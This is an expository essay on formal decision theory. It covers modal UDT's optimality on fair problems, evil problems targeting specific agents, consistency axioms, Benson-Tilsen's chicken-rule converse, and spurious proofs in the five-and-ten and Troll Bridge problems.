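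An agent can also lose without being singled out. In another variant from the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). The TDT agent one-boxes and gets $500,000 on average, while the CDT agent two-boxes and gets $501,000. If the TDT agent two-boxed as well, both would get only $1,000. One reply was that the CDT agent is still making a mistake, but one that costs it less than it costs the TDT agent. That seems right, since the CDT agent's two-boxing costs it $499,000 and the TDT agent $500,000.

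### Does the rival merely think longer?

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, thought that these problems relied on a computational trick. To choose well, the rival has to work out what the targeted agent does, so it must think longer than that agent and unsurprisingly does better. The targeted agent could do equally well if told what the rival had decided, so on this view the rival has more information but not a better way of choosing.

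Modal UDT already searches through all proofs of any length, so "longer" has to mean "with stronger axioms" here. With that reading, Christiano's explanation exactly fits the modal UDT rows of the table. The agent also succeeds if we tell it the answer. Suppose we add to PA the single true axiom B1, which states that the original agent takes action 1. The new system immediately proves that action 2 gets the best outcome, and the agent that uses it takes action 2.

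But the original agent could not have proved that it takes action 1 on its own evil problem by thinking harder. Suppose a version of modal UDT with true axioms could prove this. It could then prove that it does not take action 2, and by explosion that action 2 leads to the best outcome. It would act on that proof and take action 2, contradicting what it had proved. The rival can use the fact that the agent takes action 1 because doing so doesn't change the agent's action. The problem can fairly be called "slightly too hard for this agent", but every agent has such a problem.

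The last row of the table is harder to fit into Christiano's account, because an agent that always takes action 2 doesn't think at all and succeeds by luck. It fails on the fair problem (a1, a2), which rewards action 1, while modal UDT succeeds. Someone who chose this agent specifically for the evil problem would need to know B1, so they would be the one doing the extra thinking. This also makes a rival's success less damning, since whenever an agent misses the best available outcome on a fair problem, some program that always takes one fixed action gets it.

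On its evil problem, it seems the agent itself would not have done better by acting differently, because B describes the agent's own behavior. If the agent had taken action 2, B would also have been action 2. PA proves that the agent gets the second-best outcome without having to settle which action it takes. In the consistency problem, the agent has more reason to regret its choice, because the prize stays behind door 1 whatever it does.

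### Randomizing

Christiano also noted that the outcome in these problems jumps when the targeted agent's decision changes, and suggested that private randomness would remove the difficulty. Squark made the same point. If a theory chooses between two actions by a coin flip that Omega can't foresee, every agent has a 50 percent chance of matching the simulated action, so no rival does better.

drnickbone's original post already contained a problem that resists this remedy. Omega presents ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has calculated how likely a TDT agent is to take each box, and has put $1 million in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, it uses the one with the smallest number. The TDT agent's best policy is to choose at random with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of getting it.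 Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. With more boxes, the TDT agent's chance can be as small as one likes.

Here the rival doesn't seem to know anything that the TDT agent doesn't. The TDT agent can follow the whole calculation and see that the money is in box 1. But if its theory recommended acting on this, the simulated agent would take box 1 too, and Omega would put the money in box 2. Only the TDT agent's choice is tied to the simulation, and more thinking would not change that. The modal theorem does not cover this case because it applies only to deterministic agents.

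### What to ask of an agent instead

Manfred, another commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT*, concluded that it is pointless to demand that a good algorithm never lose. In Omega's two-box problem, a theory can meet that demand and still do badly. Suppose the theory two-boxes when Omega simulates that same theory. The opaque box is then empty for everyone, so no rival gets more than the theory's $1,000, but the theory would have received $1,000,000 by one-boxing.

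Squark defended such a theory from the viewpoint of someone choosing which agent to build. Given that the theory two-boxes, the opaque box is empty, and no other design would earn more. Manfred replied that this assumes what the theory does, when the question was what a correct theory should do. If it one-boxes, it earns $1,000,000 but does worse than a CDT agent. If it two-boxes, it gets $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000.

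Christiano proposed a more modest standard, that an agent should do at least as well as any rival whose choice it knows. Modal UDT counts as knowing a rival's choice if it can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that, under this definition, modal UDT meets the standard on every fair problem.

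## The theorem that a strong enough agent is optimal on each fair problem

Christiano proposed this standard in response to an earlier theorem by Fallenstein. For every fair problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. The axiom may depend on the problem. No single axiom works for every fair problem, because each version of modal UDT fails on its own evil problem. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had already proved a similar result for agents that search only through proofs of limited length.

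### A fair problem as a table

Take a fair problem with m actions and n outcome levels. Insert the agent that always takes action i into the formula for level j. This gives a closed formula, E(i, j), which means "action i leads to level j". For the harder two-door problem, where door 1 wins if ¬□□⊥ is true, the formulas are:

| Action | Level 1 (prize) | Level 2 (nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | ¬□□⊥ | □□⊥ |
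| Door 2 | □□⊥ | ¬□□⊥ |

The table contains everything that matters about the problem. By fairness, any agent that takes action i gets the same outcome as the agent that always takes it. GL can follow this reasoning, and for any modal agent it proves

Pj(a) ↔ (a1 ∧ E(1, j)) ∨ … ∨ (am ∧ E(m, j)).

The action variables on the right are all outside boxes. We saw earlier that every problem of this form is fair, and the equivalence shows that every fair problem can take this form. A fair problem can run the agent, but its outcome can't depend on what PA proves about the agent.

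Exactly one entry in each row is true. Let f(i) be the level of the true entry in row i. For the doors, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2, since PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

### The proof

Let A and U be the actions and outcome levels that result when modal UDT, using PA+φ, faces the problem.

1. **The best possible result.** Every agent takes some action i, and by fairness it gets level f(i). So no agent can do better than the best of the levels f(1), …, f(m). Call this level b, and let c be the first action in the search order that leads to it.
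2. **The axiom.** Let φ be E(1, f(1)) ∧ … ∧ E(m, f(m)), which states what each action really leads to. Each part is true, so φ is true.
3. **The search can find the best result.** Working in PA+φ, suppose that the agent takes action c. By fairness, it gets the same level as the agent that always takes c. By φ, that level is b. So PA+φ proves Ac → Ub.
4. **The search does not stop too early.** Suppose it stops at an earlier implication, "action i leads to level j". The agent then takes action i. Since PA+φ proves only true things, the agent gets level j, so j = f(i). But then either j is better than b, which contradicts step 1, or j = b and i comes before c, which contradicts the choice of c.

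So the search stops at the implication found in step 3, and the agent takes action c and gets level b.

Steps 1 and 3 both use fairness. Step 1 only needs it to be true that agents taking the same action get the same outcome, but step 3 needs PA+φ to prove this about modal UDT itself, which is why the definition of fairness requires a proof in GL.

Step 4 requires the system to be sound, meaning that it proves only true things. If we chose ⊥ as the extra axiom, step 3 would still hold, because the system would prove everything. But the agent would act on the first implication it checked and take the first action on its list, whatever that action led to.

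For the two-doors problem, both parts of φ are ¬□□⊥, so φ is the axiom that turns PA into PA+2. For the evil problem aimed at modal UDT with PA, φ is B1, the same axiom that earlier let the agent succeed on this problem.

### Doing as well as a known rival

Christiano suggested a stronger version, which *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves in detail. Suppose a rival decision theory faces the same fair problem, φ is true, and PA+φ proves that the rival takes action i and gets level j. Then modal UDT with PA+φ gets level j or better.

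The proof uses only one row of the table. Since the rival provably takes action i and gets level j, PA+φ proves E(i, j) by fairness. By the argument in step 3, it also proves "if modal UDT takes action i, it gets level j". The search stops at this implication or an earlier one. Every earlier implication leads to level j or better, and by soundness the agent gets the level it has proved. The rival matters only because a proof of the level it gets is also a proof of the level its action leads to, and modal UDT doesn't refer to the rival or imitate it.

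The condition requires a proof of both the rival's action and the outcome the rival gets. In the evil problem for modal UDT with PA, PA proves that the rival that does the opposite of the targeted agent gets the best outcome, but it can't prove which action that rival takes. Modal UDT with PA gets only the second-best outcome.

Fallenstein's original theorem follows if the rival is an agent that always takes a best action c. PA proves what this agent does, and the axiom E(c, b) lets us prove what it gets, so φ doesn't have to describe the other actions. In the earlier example with 1,024 plans, one true statement about one best plan would be enough.

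According to a comment under the same post, Fallenstein also checked the theorem for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken, which means it takes any action it provably will not take. The reasoning is slightly different. If PA+φ proved two different outcomes for the same action, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, contradicting soundness. So the agent can prove only the true outcome of each action, and it picks the best. If the agent requires a proven outcome for every action, as the 2011 agent did, φ must contain every row of the table.

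### Consistency axioms are enough

So far the extra axiom has been tailored to the problem. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that this is unnecessary, because a strong enough consistency axiom always works. For every fair problem there is a number N such that modal UDT with PA+n is optimal for all n ≥ N.

Since φ is closed and true, it holds from some world N up in the chain of possible worlds, so PA+N proves it. We can repeat the four-step proof with PA+N in place of PA+φ. Step 3 works because PA+N proves φ, and step 4 works because the axioms of PA+N are true. The same reasoning applies to PA+n for every n > N.

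This simplification relies on the fact that, for each closed formula, some consistency axiom settles it. The comment that reported the simplification at first called this fact an unpublished folk theorem, but a follow-up note pointed out that it was already in George Boolos's textbook on provability logic. *On GL* (Boolos 2010), a chapter of that book, proves the normal form theorem mentioned earlier, by which every closed formula is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. If k is the largest number of boxes in such a combination, the axiom ¬□ᵏ⊥ makes every □ⁱ⊥ in it false. Only ⊤, ⊥ and connectives remain, so PA+k proves or refutes the formula.

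We can also find an upper limit for N by counting the distinct boxed formulas in the table. If there are k of them, all the table's values settle by world k, so PA+k is strong enough. The simulating version of Newcomb's problem has no boxes, so PA itself suffices. The harder two-door problem has two boxed formulas, □⊥ and □□⊥, and needs PA+2 if the agent lists door 1 first. The count can be too high. The evil problem for modal UDT with PA, once simplified, contains the same two boxed formulas, but PA+1 is enough.

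Below N, a stronger system can do worse than a weaker one. The following results are for the harder two-door problem when door 1 is both first on the list and the default:

| System | Why the search ends | Door opened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | it finds no proof | 1 | prize |
| PA+1 | it proves that door 2 loses | 2 | nothing |
| PA+2 and up | it proves that door 1 wins | 1 | prize |

With PA, the agent wins only because its default happens to be right. PA+1 is just strong enough for it to prove something about the losing door, and it acts on that proof. So while N is unknown, adding one more consistency axiom is not guaranteed to help, and can even make the agent lose a prize it would otherwise have won.

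Another of Solovay's theorems, which Saitou and Noguchi have checked in Lean, helps explain what the extra axioms contribute. It implies that a closed formula is true if and only if GL proves it from assumptions of the form □B → B, one for each boxed formula □B inside it. Each assumption means "if PA proves B, then B is true". For ¬□□⊥, the assumptions are □□⊥ → □⊥ and □⊥ → ⊥, which together imply ¬□□⊥. So for any particular fair problem, giving modal UDT the right few assumptions of this form as axioms is enough to make it optimal, without any special information about the doors or boxes.

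The consistency form depends on the limited vocabulary of GL. Barasz and colleagues mention that no PA+n can settle whether PA+ω, which combines the axioms of all the systems PA+n, is consistent. Suppose a prize is behind door 1 if PA+ω is consistent and behind door 2 otherwise. Then no PA+n can prove where the prize is. Fallenstein's original argument still works, because we can add the true sentence itself as an axiom, but we are no longer guaranteed that some PA+n is strong enough. Richer modal logics can have the same difficulty. Interpretability logic (IL), for example, extends provability logic by expressing when one theory can interpret another. *On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) reports that most closed formulas of IL have equivalents in GL, but some do not.

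### Must an optimal agent play chicken?

Fallenstein's theorem shows that one particular design can succeed, but other designs might too. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proved a kind of converse in 2014. If an agent is optimal in every sufficiently simple universe, it must behave like UDT with the chicken rule.

The setting is more general than modal logic in some respects. The agent can be any algorithm that chooses from a finite list of actions, and payoffs can be any whole number from 0 up. The agent learns about its universe only by asking an oracle whether PA proves statements of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u". Benson-Tilsen makes two further assumptions:

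- The universe is transparent, which means that for each action there is some payoff u for which PA proves this statement.
- The agent reaches a decision whatever pattern of answers it might get from the oracle.

Transparency is a stricter condition than fairness. The two-door problems are fair but not transparent, since PA can't prove what either door leads to. In a transparent universe, the agent needs no axioms beyond PA to be optimal.

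For each action, the oracle's answers follow one of two patterns. Usually it answers "yes" for the action's true payoff and "no" for all others. But if PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every payoff for that action by explosion, so the oracle answers "yes" to all of them.

Benson-Tilsen used these patterns to calculate what any such agent does. We first suppose that every payoff is provable for every action, and see which action the agent takes. We then replace the answers for that action with its true payoff, and see what the agent does now. We continue until the agent repeats an action, which is the one it really takes.

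Benson-Tilsen's proof applies Löb's theorem repeatedly, but if the agent and universe consist of modal formulas, we can instead evaluate them at each world in the chain, in order. At world 0 everything is provable. Once the agent takes an action at some world, only the true payoff for that action remains provable at higher worlds. For an action the agent hasn't yet taken, every payoff is still provable. When the agent repeats an action, the provable payoffs don't change, so it repeats that action at all higher worlds.

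Benson-Tilsen (2014) earlier studied a narrower class of agents that illustrates the result, in *UDT with known search order*. For each action, such an agent checks possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose action 1 pays $200, action 2 pays $150, and ties go to action 2. The table compares an agent that checks $100 first with one that checks $1,000 first, listing the recorded payoff for action 1 and then for action 2.

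| World | Recorded when $100 comes first | Action | Recorded when $1,000 comes first | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100, $100 | 2 | $1,000, $1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | $100, $150 | 2 | $1,000, $150 | 1 |
| 2 and up | $100, $150 | 2 | $200, $150 | 1 |

The agent that starts at $100 takes action 2 at every world, so the true payoff of action 1 never affects it, even if that payoff is a million dollars. The agent that starts at $1,000 tries both actions at low worlds, so from world 2 upward it compares their true payoffs.

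The general argument is the same. Suppose the calculation ends before the agent has taken some action a. The payoff of a did not affect the agent's choices, so we can raise it above all the others without changing what the agent does. The agent then misses the highest payoff in a universe that is just a table of actions and payoffs. To be optimal in every such universe, an agent must take each action once during the calculation. At each step before the last, it must choose an action for which every payoff is provable. These are the actions it provably will not take, so this requirement is the chicken rule. When no such actions remain, the agent sees only true payoffs and must choose the highest.

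The result is the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, except that the order in which an optimal agent applies the chicken rule can depend on the payoffs of the actions it has already checked.

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but its search order has a similar effect. If the agent provably will not take an action, that action provably leads to every level, including the best. Since the search begins with the best level, the agent takes such an action immediately. In the 2014 paper, Benson-Tilsen likewise found that an agent with a fixed search order is guaranteed to be optimal only if its search starts, for every action, with a value at least as high as any possible payoff.

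The two assumptions limit the converse. The agent needs to reach a decision only for the patterns of answers that come up in the calculation. Benson-Tilsen left open whether an agent that runs forever on some other pattern could still be optimal. Transparency excludes many problems with more than one agent. If another agent also consults an oracle about PA, PA can't rule out that this oracle answers "yes" to everything, so PA often can't prove what will happen.

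### How far the guarantee reaches

Fallenstein's theorem doesn't provide a single agent that is optimal on every fair problem. A designer who doesn't know which problem the agent will face can choose a large n, but some fair problem will always require a larger one.

The theorem also states only that a suitable n exists. Counting boxes gives a safe value of n, but this requires the problem's formulas, and anyone who has those can evaluate them along the chain and read off the best action without using modal UDT.

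A program could carry out this calculation and be optimal on every fair modal problem. This wouldn't contradict the theorem about evil problems, because the program is not a modal decision theory. It reads how the problem is written, whereas a modal decision theory responds only to what is provable about the outcomes. But the same difficulty would return outside the modal format, because a universe written as ordinary code could run the program on the universe's own source code and reward any action except the one the program chooses.

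For unfair problems, the proof fails at step 1 because an action may not have a single outcome. Against the proving predictor, for example, f has no value for one-boxing. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any particular outcome for modal UDT on unfair problems.

"Optimal" here is relative to other agents that could take modal UDT's place in the same problem, not to what modal UDT itself would have got by acting differently. A fair problem with m actions has at most m results to compare, however many possible agents there are.

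In the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, no program can meet the same standard. An opponent might cooperate with every program except one, and that program would then do worse than any other program would in its place, whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues give a less direct example called TrollBot, which cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. With the payoffs used earlier, a program that always cooperates gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot gets 1.

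They also state that if two modal agents don't behave identically toward every modal agent, some modal opponent cooperates with the first and defects against the second, and another does the reverse. Each agent can therefore be at a disadvantage against some opponent. TrollBot responds to how a program would treat another agent, which is a kind of dependence that fairness rules out. The program's move against TrollBot makes no difference to how TrollBot treats it.

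## Proofs that mislead the agent about actions it does not take

Modal UDT's guarantee on fair problems depends partly on the order in which it searches for proofs. Agents that search for the same kind of proof less carefully can fail on a problem with no predictor, no copies and no unprovable facts.

### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "taking the $5 yields x, and taking the $10 yields y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though the universe pays out the value of whichever bill it takes.

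To see why, let A5 and A10 mean that the agent takes the $5 or the $10, and let the search be unlimited. Only three pairs have x greater than y. If x is 10, the statement contradicts itself, because it implies that the agent takes neither bill. That leaves x = 5 and y = 0. "Taking the $5 yields $5" is trivially true. "Taking the $10 yields nothing" could be true only if the agent does not take the $10, so it is equivalent to A5. The agent therefore satisfies

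A5 ↔ □A5.

By Löb's theorem, the solution is ⊤, so the agent provably takes the $5.

On the chain of worlds, the mistake starts at world 0 and persists. Everything is provable at world 0, including the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing," so the agent takes the $5. Because the agent doesn't take the $10, the statement is true at world 0. It is therefore also provable at world 1, where the agent takes the $5 again, and the same reasoning applies at each later world. The statement could be false only at a world where the agent takes the $10, and there is no such world.

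Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because of a proof that exists only because the agent rejects the $10. Every step of the proof is valid and its conclusion is true, so neither checking it more carefully nor thinking for longer would help.

This agent treats the two bills unequally, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent that treats them equally could record the first payoff it proves for each bill and take the bill with the higher payoff. Benson-Tilsen shows that this agent can fail too. Suppose it first checks whether the $5 bill yields $5 and whether the $10 bill yields nothing. At world 0 it records $5 and $0, takes the $5, and does the same at every later world. The argument relies on the order of the search being provable in PA. If the argument worked for every order, PA could also prove that the agent takes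 the $10, and would be inconsistent.

### Valid proofs from a bad source

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program. The universe returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 otherwise. The agent checks the proof and, if it is a valid proof that some action is best, takes that action.

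The second program looks only for a proof of the statement X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which takes action 1. X is then true, because the agent takes no other action. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X and, by Löb's theorem, proves X. The agent receives a valid proof, checks it correctly, and gets 5 instead of 10.

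Such a program can arise by accident. Suppose the universe carries out a long calculation before paying 10. The ordinary proof that the other action pays 10 must work through this calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A program that tries short proofs first could therefore find the spurious proof first.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using length to recognize spurious proofs, calling "if P, then Q" silly if P has a shorter disproof, or Q a shorter proof, than the conditional itself. A reply pointed out that one can change a formal system to lengthen some proofs and not others, without changing what it proves. The test would then give different answers, and Löb's theorem could again mislead the agent. Any proof that the agent behaves well would have to depend on how the system lists its proofs.

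### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov worked out a different remedy in April 2011, the chicken rule mentioned earlier. Under this rule, before looking for proofs about payoffs, an agent takes any action that it provably will not take. This became known as playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

The rule never takes effect, because PA would first have to prove something false about the agent. There is therefore no action that PA proves the agent won't take, so spurious proofs are impossible.

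The table shows what happens if we add the rule to Demski and Garrabrant's agent and let it check the $10 bill first.

| World | Without the rule | With the rule | Reason for the second agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $10 | "the agent does not take the $10" is provable |
| 1 | $5 | $5 | "the agent does not take the $5" is provable |
| 2 and up | $5 | $10 | neither is provable, and the search finds no case for the $5 |

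The second agent takes one bill at the lowest world and the other at the next. This rules out any proof that it will not take the $5 and any proof that it will not take the $10, and it takes the $10 at every world from world 2 up.

Benson-Tilsen calls the rule "not wholly satisfactory", because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

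### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule, but its search order has a similar effect. Demski pointed this out in a comment on cousin_it's post introducing the modal version.

Spurious proofs can still exist, but we can prove that they do no harm. Let PA prove ¬Ai for some action i.

1. By explosion, PA also proves Ai → U1, "action i leads to the best level".
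2. The agent checks all implications about level 1 before any others, so its search stops at level 1.
3. It takes some action k for which PA proves Ak → U1. Since PA proves only true things, the agent gets level 1.

The same proof works for PA+n, whose axioms are also true. So whenever modal UDT misses the best level, there are no spurious proofs about any of its actions.

After cousin_it wrote that spurious implications were unprovable, Fallenstein pointed out that the result has to take this "either-or" form. If modal UDT lists the $10 first in the five-and-ten problem, the first implication it checks is "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10", which PA proves immediately. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $10 and, by explosion, that if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10. This second proof is spurious, but by then the agent has already chosen the $10. If the agent lists the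 $5 first, its formula for taking the $5 is □⊥. PA can't refute that formula, so there is no spurious proof, and the agent again takes the $10.

The guarantee covers only modal UDT's judgment of its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein apply the same search to a different agent. This agent can choose High, Med or Low for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but it always chooses Low. PA proves that the agent does not choose Med, so it also proves that if the agent chooses Med, it gets 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

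### A penalty for the unexpected

A proof can mislead an agent even if it is not spurious. If modal UDT misses the best level, PA refutes none of its actions, so the agent takes each action at some world on the chain. A proof about an action is then based on at least one world where the agent takes it, but that world may be a poor guide to what the action really leads to.

Fallenstein built a variant of the five-and-ten problem around this weakness. Action 2 always leads to level 2. Action 1 leads to level 1, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to level 3:

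- P1 = a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1,
- P2 = a2,
- P3 = a1 ∧ □¬a1.

No agent actually suffers the penalty. If an agent takes action 1, there is no proof that it doesn't, so it gets level 1. Action 1 is the better choice. The table shows what modal UDT does if it lists action 1 first.

| World | Agent using PA | Its level | Agent using PA+1 | Its level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
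| 2 and up | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At world 0, PA proves everything, including that the agent does not take action 1. The agent using PA takes action 1 there and gets the penalty, which rules out a proof of "action 1 leads to level 1" at all higher worlds. At world 1 it can still prove that action 2 leads to level 1, so it takes action 2, and this rules out that proof at higher worlds too. From world 2 up, it acts on the true statement that action 2 leads to level 2. Since the agent takes action 1 only at world 0, the penalty there is enough for PA to prove that action 1 leads to level 3.

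PA+1 excludes world 0. At world 1, PA+1 is still inconsistent and proves everything, so the agent using it takes action 1 again. But the penalty depends on PA, which no longer proves that the agent avoids action 1. The agent gets level 1 at world 1 and every higher world, so PA+1 proves that action 1 leads to level 1.

Fallenstein first said that stronger systems also fail, and later that the argument applies only to PA. Each statement is correct for one search order. PA+1 and all stronger systems succeed if the agent lists action 1 first, but every PA+n fails if it lists action 2 first. In the second case, the agent takes action 2 at worlds 0 to n and first tries action 1 at world n+1. Since it hasn't taken action 1 at any lower world, PA proves at that world that it never does. The agent gets the penalty and goes back to action 2 for good, so using a stronger system only delays the failure.

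The optimality theorem doesn't rule out such a failure, because the problem is unfair. An agent that always takes action 1 and one that takes it only if PA is consistent both take action 1 at world 1. But at world 1 PA proves whatever holds at world 0, where the second agent takes action 2, so PA proves that the second agent does not take action 1. At world 1, the first agent therefore gets level 1 and the second gets level 3. In reality both get level 1, but GL cannot prove that agents taking the same action always get the same level.

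### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a fair problem with a similar effect. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, and being blown up is worth −10. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse path through the stream, which is worth 0. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. With a1 for crossing and a2 for staying off the bridge, the levels are:

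- P1 = a1 ∧ ¬□⊥,
- P2 = a2,
- P3 = a1 ∧ □⊥.

PA is consistent, so crossing is safe. If modal UDT lists crossing first, its run is the same as in Fallenstein's problem. The agent using PA crosses only at world 0, where the bridge blows up, and from then on it stays off the bridge. The agent using PA+1 crosses safely. The two problems differ when the agent lists action 2 first:

| Problem | Listed first | Modal UDT using PA | Using PA+1 or stronger |
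|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein's problem | action 1 | level 2 | level 1 |
| Fallenstein's problem | action 2 | level 2 | level 2 |
| Troll Bridge | action 1 (cross) | level 2 | level 1 |
| Troll Bridge | action 2 (stay off) | level 1 | level 1 |

In the last row, the agent stays off the bridge at world 0, the only world where the bridge would blow up. PA can therefore prove that crossing is safe if the agent crosses, and the agent crosses.

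If the agent lists crossing first, Löb's theorem also explains why PA proves that crossing is disastrous. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. PA always proves that staying off the bridge leads to level 2, so the search never goes past that implication. The agent must have crossed because PA proves that crossing leads to level 1 or level 2.
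3. Together with C, this means that PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. By explosion, PA then proves that crossing leads to level 1, which is the first implication in the search. PA can verify that it has this proof and that the agent acts on it, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

This shows that □C → C, and PA can follow the whole argument. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

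Stuart, a commenter on *Troll Bridge*, noticed a possible gap in the original proof, which applies Löb's theorem after assuming that the agent crosses. That step is invalid in general, because A → (□B → B) does not imply A → B. The version above avoids the gap because C already includes the condition "if the agent crosses".

Stuart had also objected that the result depends too much on the agent's code, because a different default action would break the argument. The last row of the table supports this objection. Demski answered that the troll can be adapted to the agent. If the agent is modal UDT with PA and lists staying off first, the troll only needs to blow up the bridge if PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥). The agent then stays off the bridge at world 0, crosses and is blown up at world 1, and stays off from world 2 onward. This version is also fair, so a strong enough system still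 solves it.

The example first appeared without a troll in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that this yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2, which yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent's equation is a1 ↔ □(a1 → ¬□⊥), whose solution is □⊥, so the agent takes action 2.

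Scott Garrabrant's conjecture, named in the title, was about using proofs to determine what would follow from a false statement. The example is a problem for it because PA proves that action 1 yields 0 and does not prove that it yields anything else. By the conjecture's standard, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. The post also describes a version with a limit n on the length of the agent's proofs, where PA can prove both that action 1 yields 10 and that it doesn't. The length of the misleading proof grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be too long for the agent to find. So preferring shorter proofs would favor the wrong answer here.

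### A definition of "would have"

The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents that could take its place. By that standard, it does badly in both problems when it uses PA and lists action 1 first, since an agent that always takes action 1 gets level 1. But one can also ask whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently. *Third-person counterfactuals* contains Fallenstein's attempt to make this question precise. Let A be an agent's list of closed formulas and U the resulting universe. Action i leads to level j if

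- GL proves Ai → Uj, and
- GL does not prove ¬Ai.

The second condition excludes spurious proofs. If GL proves ¬Ai, the definition gives no answer about action i, because there is no world where the agent takes it. For the agent that always chooses Low, the definition gives no answer about High or Med, whereas the simple search recommended Med. The definition also gives no answer if action i leads to different levels at different worlds. Fallenstein calls such an action ambiguous.

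If every action leads to some level, modal UDT always chooses the best action. Let b be the best level that any action leads to. The search stops at b at the latest. It can't stop at a better level, because GL would then prove two different levels for the same action, and would therefore prove that the agent doesn't take it, which the definition excludes. Fallenstein called this result "rather trivial", since "best" is defined here by the same kind of proof that modal UDT uses to choose.

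The definition works as intended on the original two-door problem, where door 1 wins if PA is consistent. If modal UDT with PA lists door 1 first, it opens door 1 at world 0, where it loses, and at world 2, where it wins. Door 1 is therefore ambiguous, a sign that the agent may be missing something.

Fallenstein's own problem produces no warning. With action 1 listed first, the solutions for modal UDT using PA are

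A = (□⊥, ¬□⊥) and U = (⊥, ¬□⊥, □⊥).

GL proves A1 → U3 and A2 → U2, and it refutes neither action. By the definition, action 1 leads to level 3 and action 2 leads to level 2, so the agent's choice of action 2 is optimal. But every agent that actually takes action 1 gets level 1.

A comment under the post suggests a broader definition that would allow true extra axioms in the proofs. We can test it with the axioms of PA+n. The broader definition helps with the two doors. PA+1 proves that door 1 wins if the agent opens it, and can't prove that the agent leaves door 1 shut, because the agent opens it at world 2. But the definition doesn't help with Fallenstein's problem, because PA proves that action 1 leads to level 3, and every stronger PA+n proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.

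Another comment proposes an agent that moves on to PA+1 only if PA's answers are ambiguous. In Fallenstein's problem, PA gives a definite answer for both actions, so this agent would never reach PA+1.

### Is the agent at fault, or its idea of "would"?

The agent reasons correctly from what it can prove, so the more likely culprit is the way it uses proofs to judge actions it doesn't take. A comparison of three problems supports this view. In the third, action 1 simply leads to the worst level:

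| Problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein's problem | a1 ∧ ¬□¬a1 | a2 | a1 ∧ □¬a1 |
| Troll Bridge | a1 ∧ ¬□⊥ | a2 | a1 ∧ □⊥ |
| Action 1 is simply bad | ⊥ | a2 | a1 |

For modal UDT with PA and with action 1 listed first, all three problems have the same solutions, the lists A and U given above. But an agent that always takes action 1 gets level 1 in the first two problems and level 3 in the last. A definition that depends only on A and U therefore can't distinguish these cases. The problem's formulas show which level action 1 really leads to before we insert the agent, but the solutions no longer contain that information.

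In Troll Bridge, if an agent using PA lists crossing first in its search order, it proves that crossing is disastrous. If it lists staying off first, it proves that crossing is safe. The bridge and the troll are the same in both cases. Changing the order only changes which worlds the agent crosses in, so the proof can't be a reliable judgment about the bridge.

*A Counterexample* describes the mistake as reasoning "causally backwards". The agent's search for a proof causes its action, but the derivation in PA of what would happen if the agent took action 1 goes from the action back to its cause. If the agent took action 1, the search must have succeeded, so PA must be inconsistent. The post compares this with the usual treatment of interventions in causal diagrams, which cuts the links between an action and its causes and then follows only the action's effects. According to the post, nobody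 has a good equivalent for logical facts.

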